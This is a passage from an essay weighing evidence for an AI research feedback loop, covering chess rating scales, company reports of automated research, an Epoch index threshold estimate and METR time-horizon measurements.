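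Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding, weather forecasts and the search for oil. He also notes that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, although few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The straight line in chess ratings depends partly on the scale. Ratings are defined so that a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds measure how good a program is at research, so chess can't confirm or rule out an explosion. Felten says only that he finds diminishing returns in machine design very plausible, and that those who predict an explosion have to explain why they wouldn't occur.

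The loop depends on whether a given improvement in AI increases research enough to produce the next improvement of the same size. The answer is the same whichever scale is used to measure intelligence.

### The evidence of 2026

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) warns that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". Better AI may not help with the part of research that holds back progress, and more research may not lead to better AI, so each step needs its own evidence.

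A good deal of evidence supports the first step, but most of it comes from the companies themselves. The September paper by Hinton, Bengio and others cites Anthropic's report that its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

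A rise from 1% to 26% is very fast, but it may not have made research much faster yet. If people no longer had to do 26% of the work and the rest took them as long as before, they could do at most about 35% more research in the same time. At 90%, they could do at most ten times as much. Most of the gain would therefore come when automation is nearly complete.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. They estimate that software has to become about 15% more efficient to gain one point on the index with the same computing power. With a return to research of 1, this takes about 15% more research effort. A one-point gain therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive to bring about the next. They estimate the actual figure at around 9% since the arrival of coding agents,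 AI systems that write and edit software on their own, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

At 9%, each point gained leads to roughly 0.6 of another, which leads to 0.36 of a third, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. A loop of this strength could therefore make progress much faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

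The threshold depends heavily on how fast AI software has been improving. They assume its efficiency triples each year but also cite other estimates. The next table uses two of these other estimates in their formula and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
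| 3-fold (their assumption) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate were right, the present 9% would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

The 9% may be too high, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Reported gains were 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers and about 4 times in an Anthropic document on one of its models. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from writing everything themselves, to using chatbots for short snippets, to using agents that edit entire files.

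OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reproduces a company chart of the daily cost of a typical OpenAI researcher's coding agents. The cost rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. This measures how much AI the researchers used, and it could rise steeply even if much of the extra work had little value.

Evidence for the second step, from more research to better AI, is weaker. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The pace has been roughly steady since then. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The speed-up came before coding agents, so they can't have caused it.

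At 15 points a year, a gain of 9% per point would multiply researchers' productivity by about 3.6 each year. Surprisingly, the index shows no sign of this. Further progress may have become harder at about the same rate, or the reported gains may be too large. The effects may also take time to appear, since a model released in September depends on research done many months earlier. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which fits the more sceptical interpretation.

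Another measure comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and another economist who worked with the group explain that they study the loop to forecast what AI will be able to do. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The tasks are now too short to test the best models. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and in May it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The measure therefore can't show whether progress has sped up again since the spring.

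Even clear evidence of an accelerating loop in AI research would be weak support for a law that runs from genes to networks. The return to AI research is estimated from a few years of work on software, and the estimate would be the same if biological evolution had never sped up. An accelerating loop would show that another fast stage had followed the earlier ones, but not that they had caused it or followed the same growth equation. Likewise, a stall in AI research for lack of chips wouldn't change the fact that stone tools improved faster in the last 600,000 years than in the two million before.
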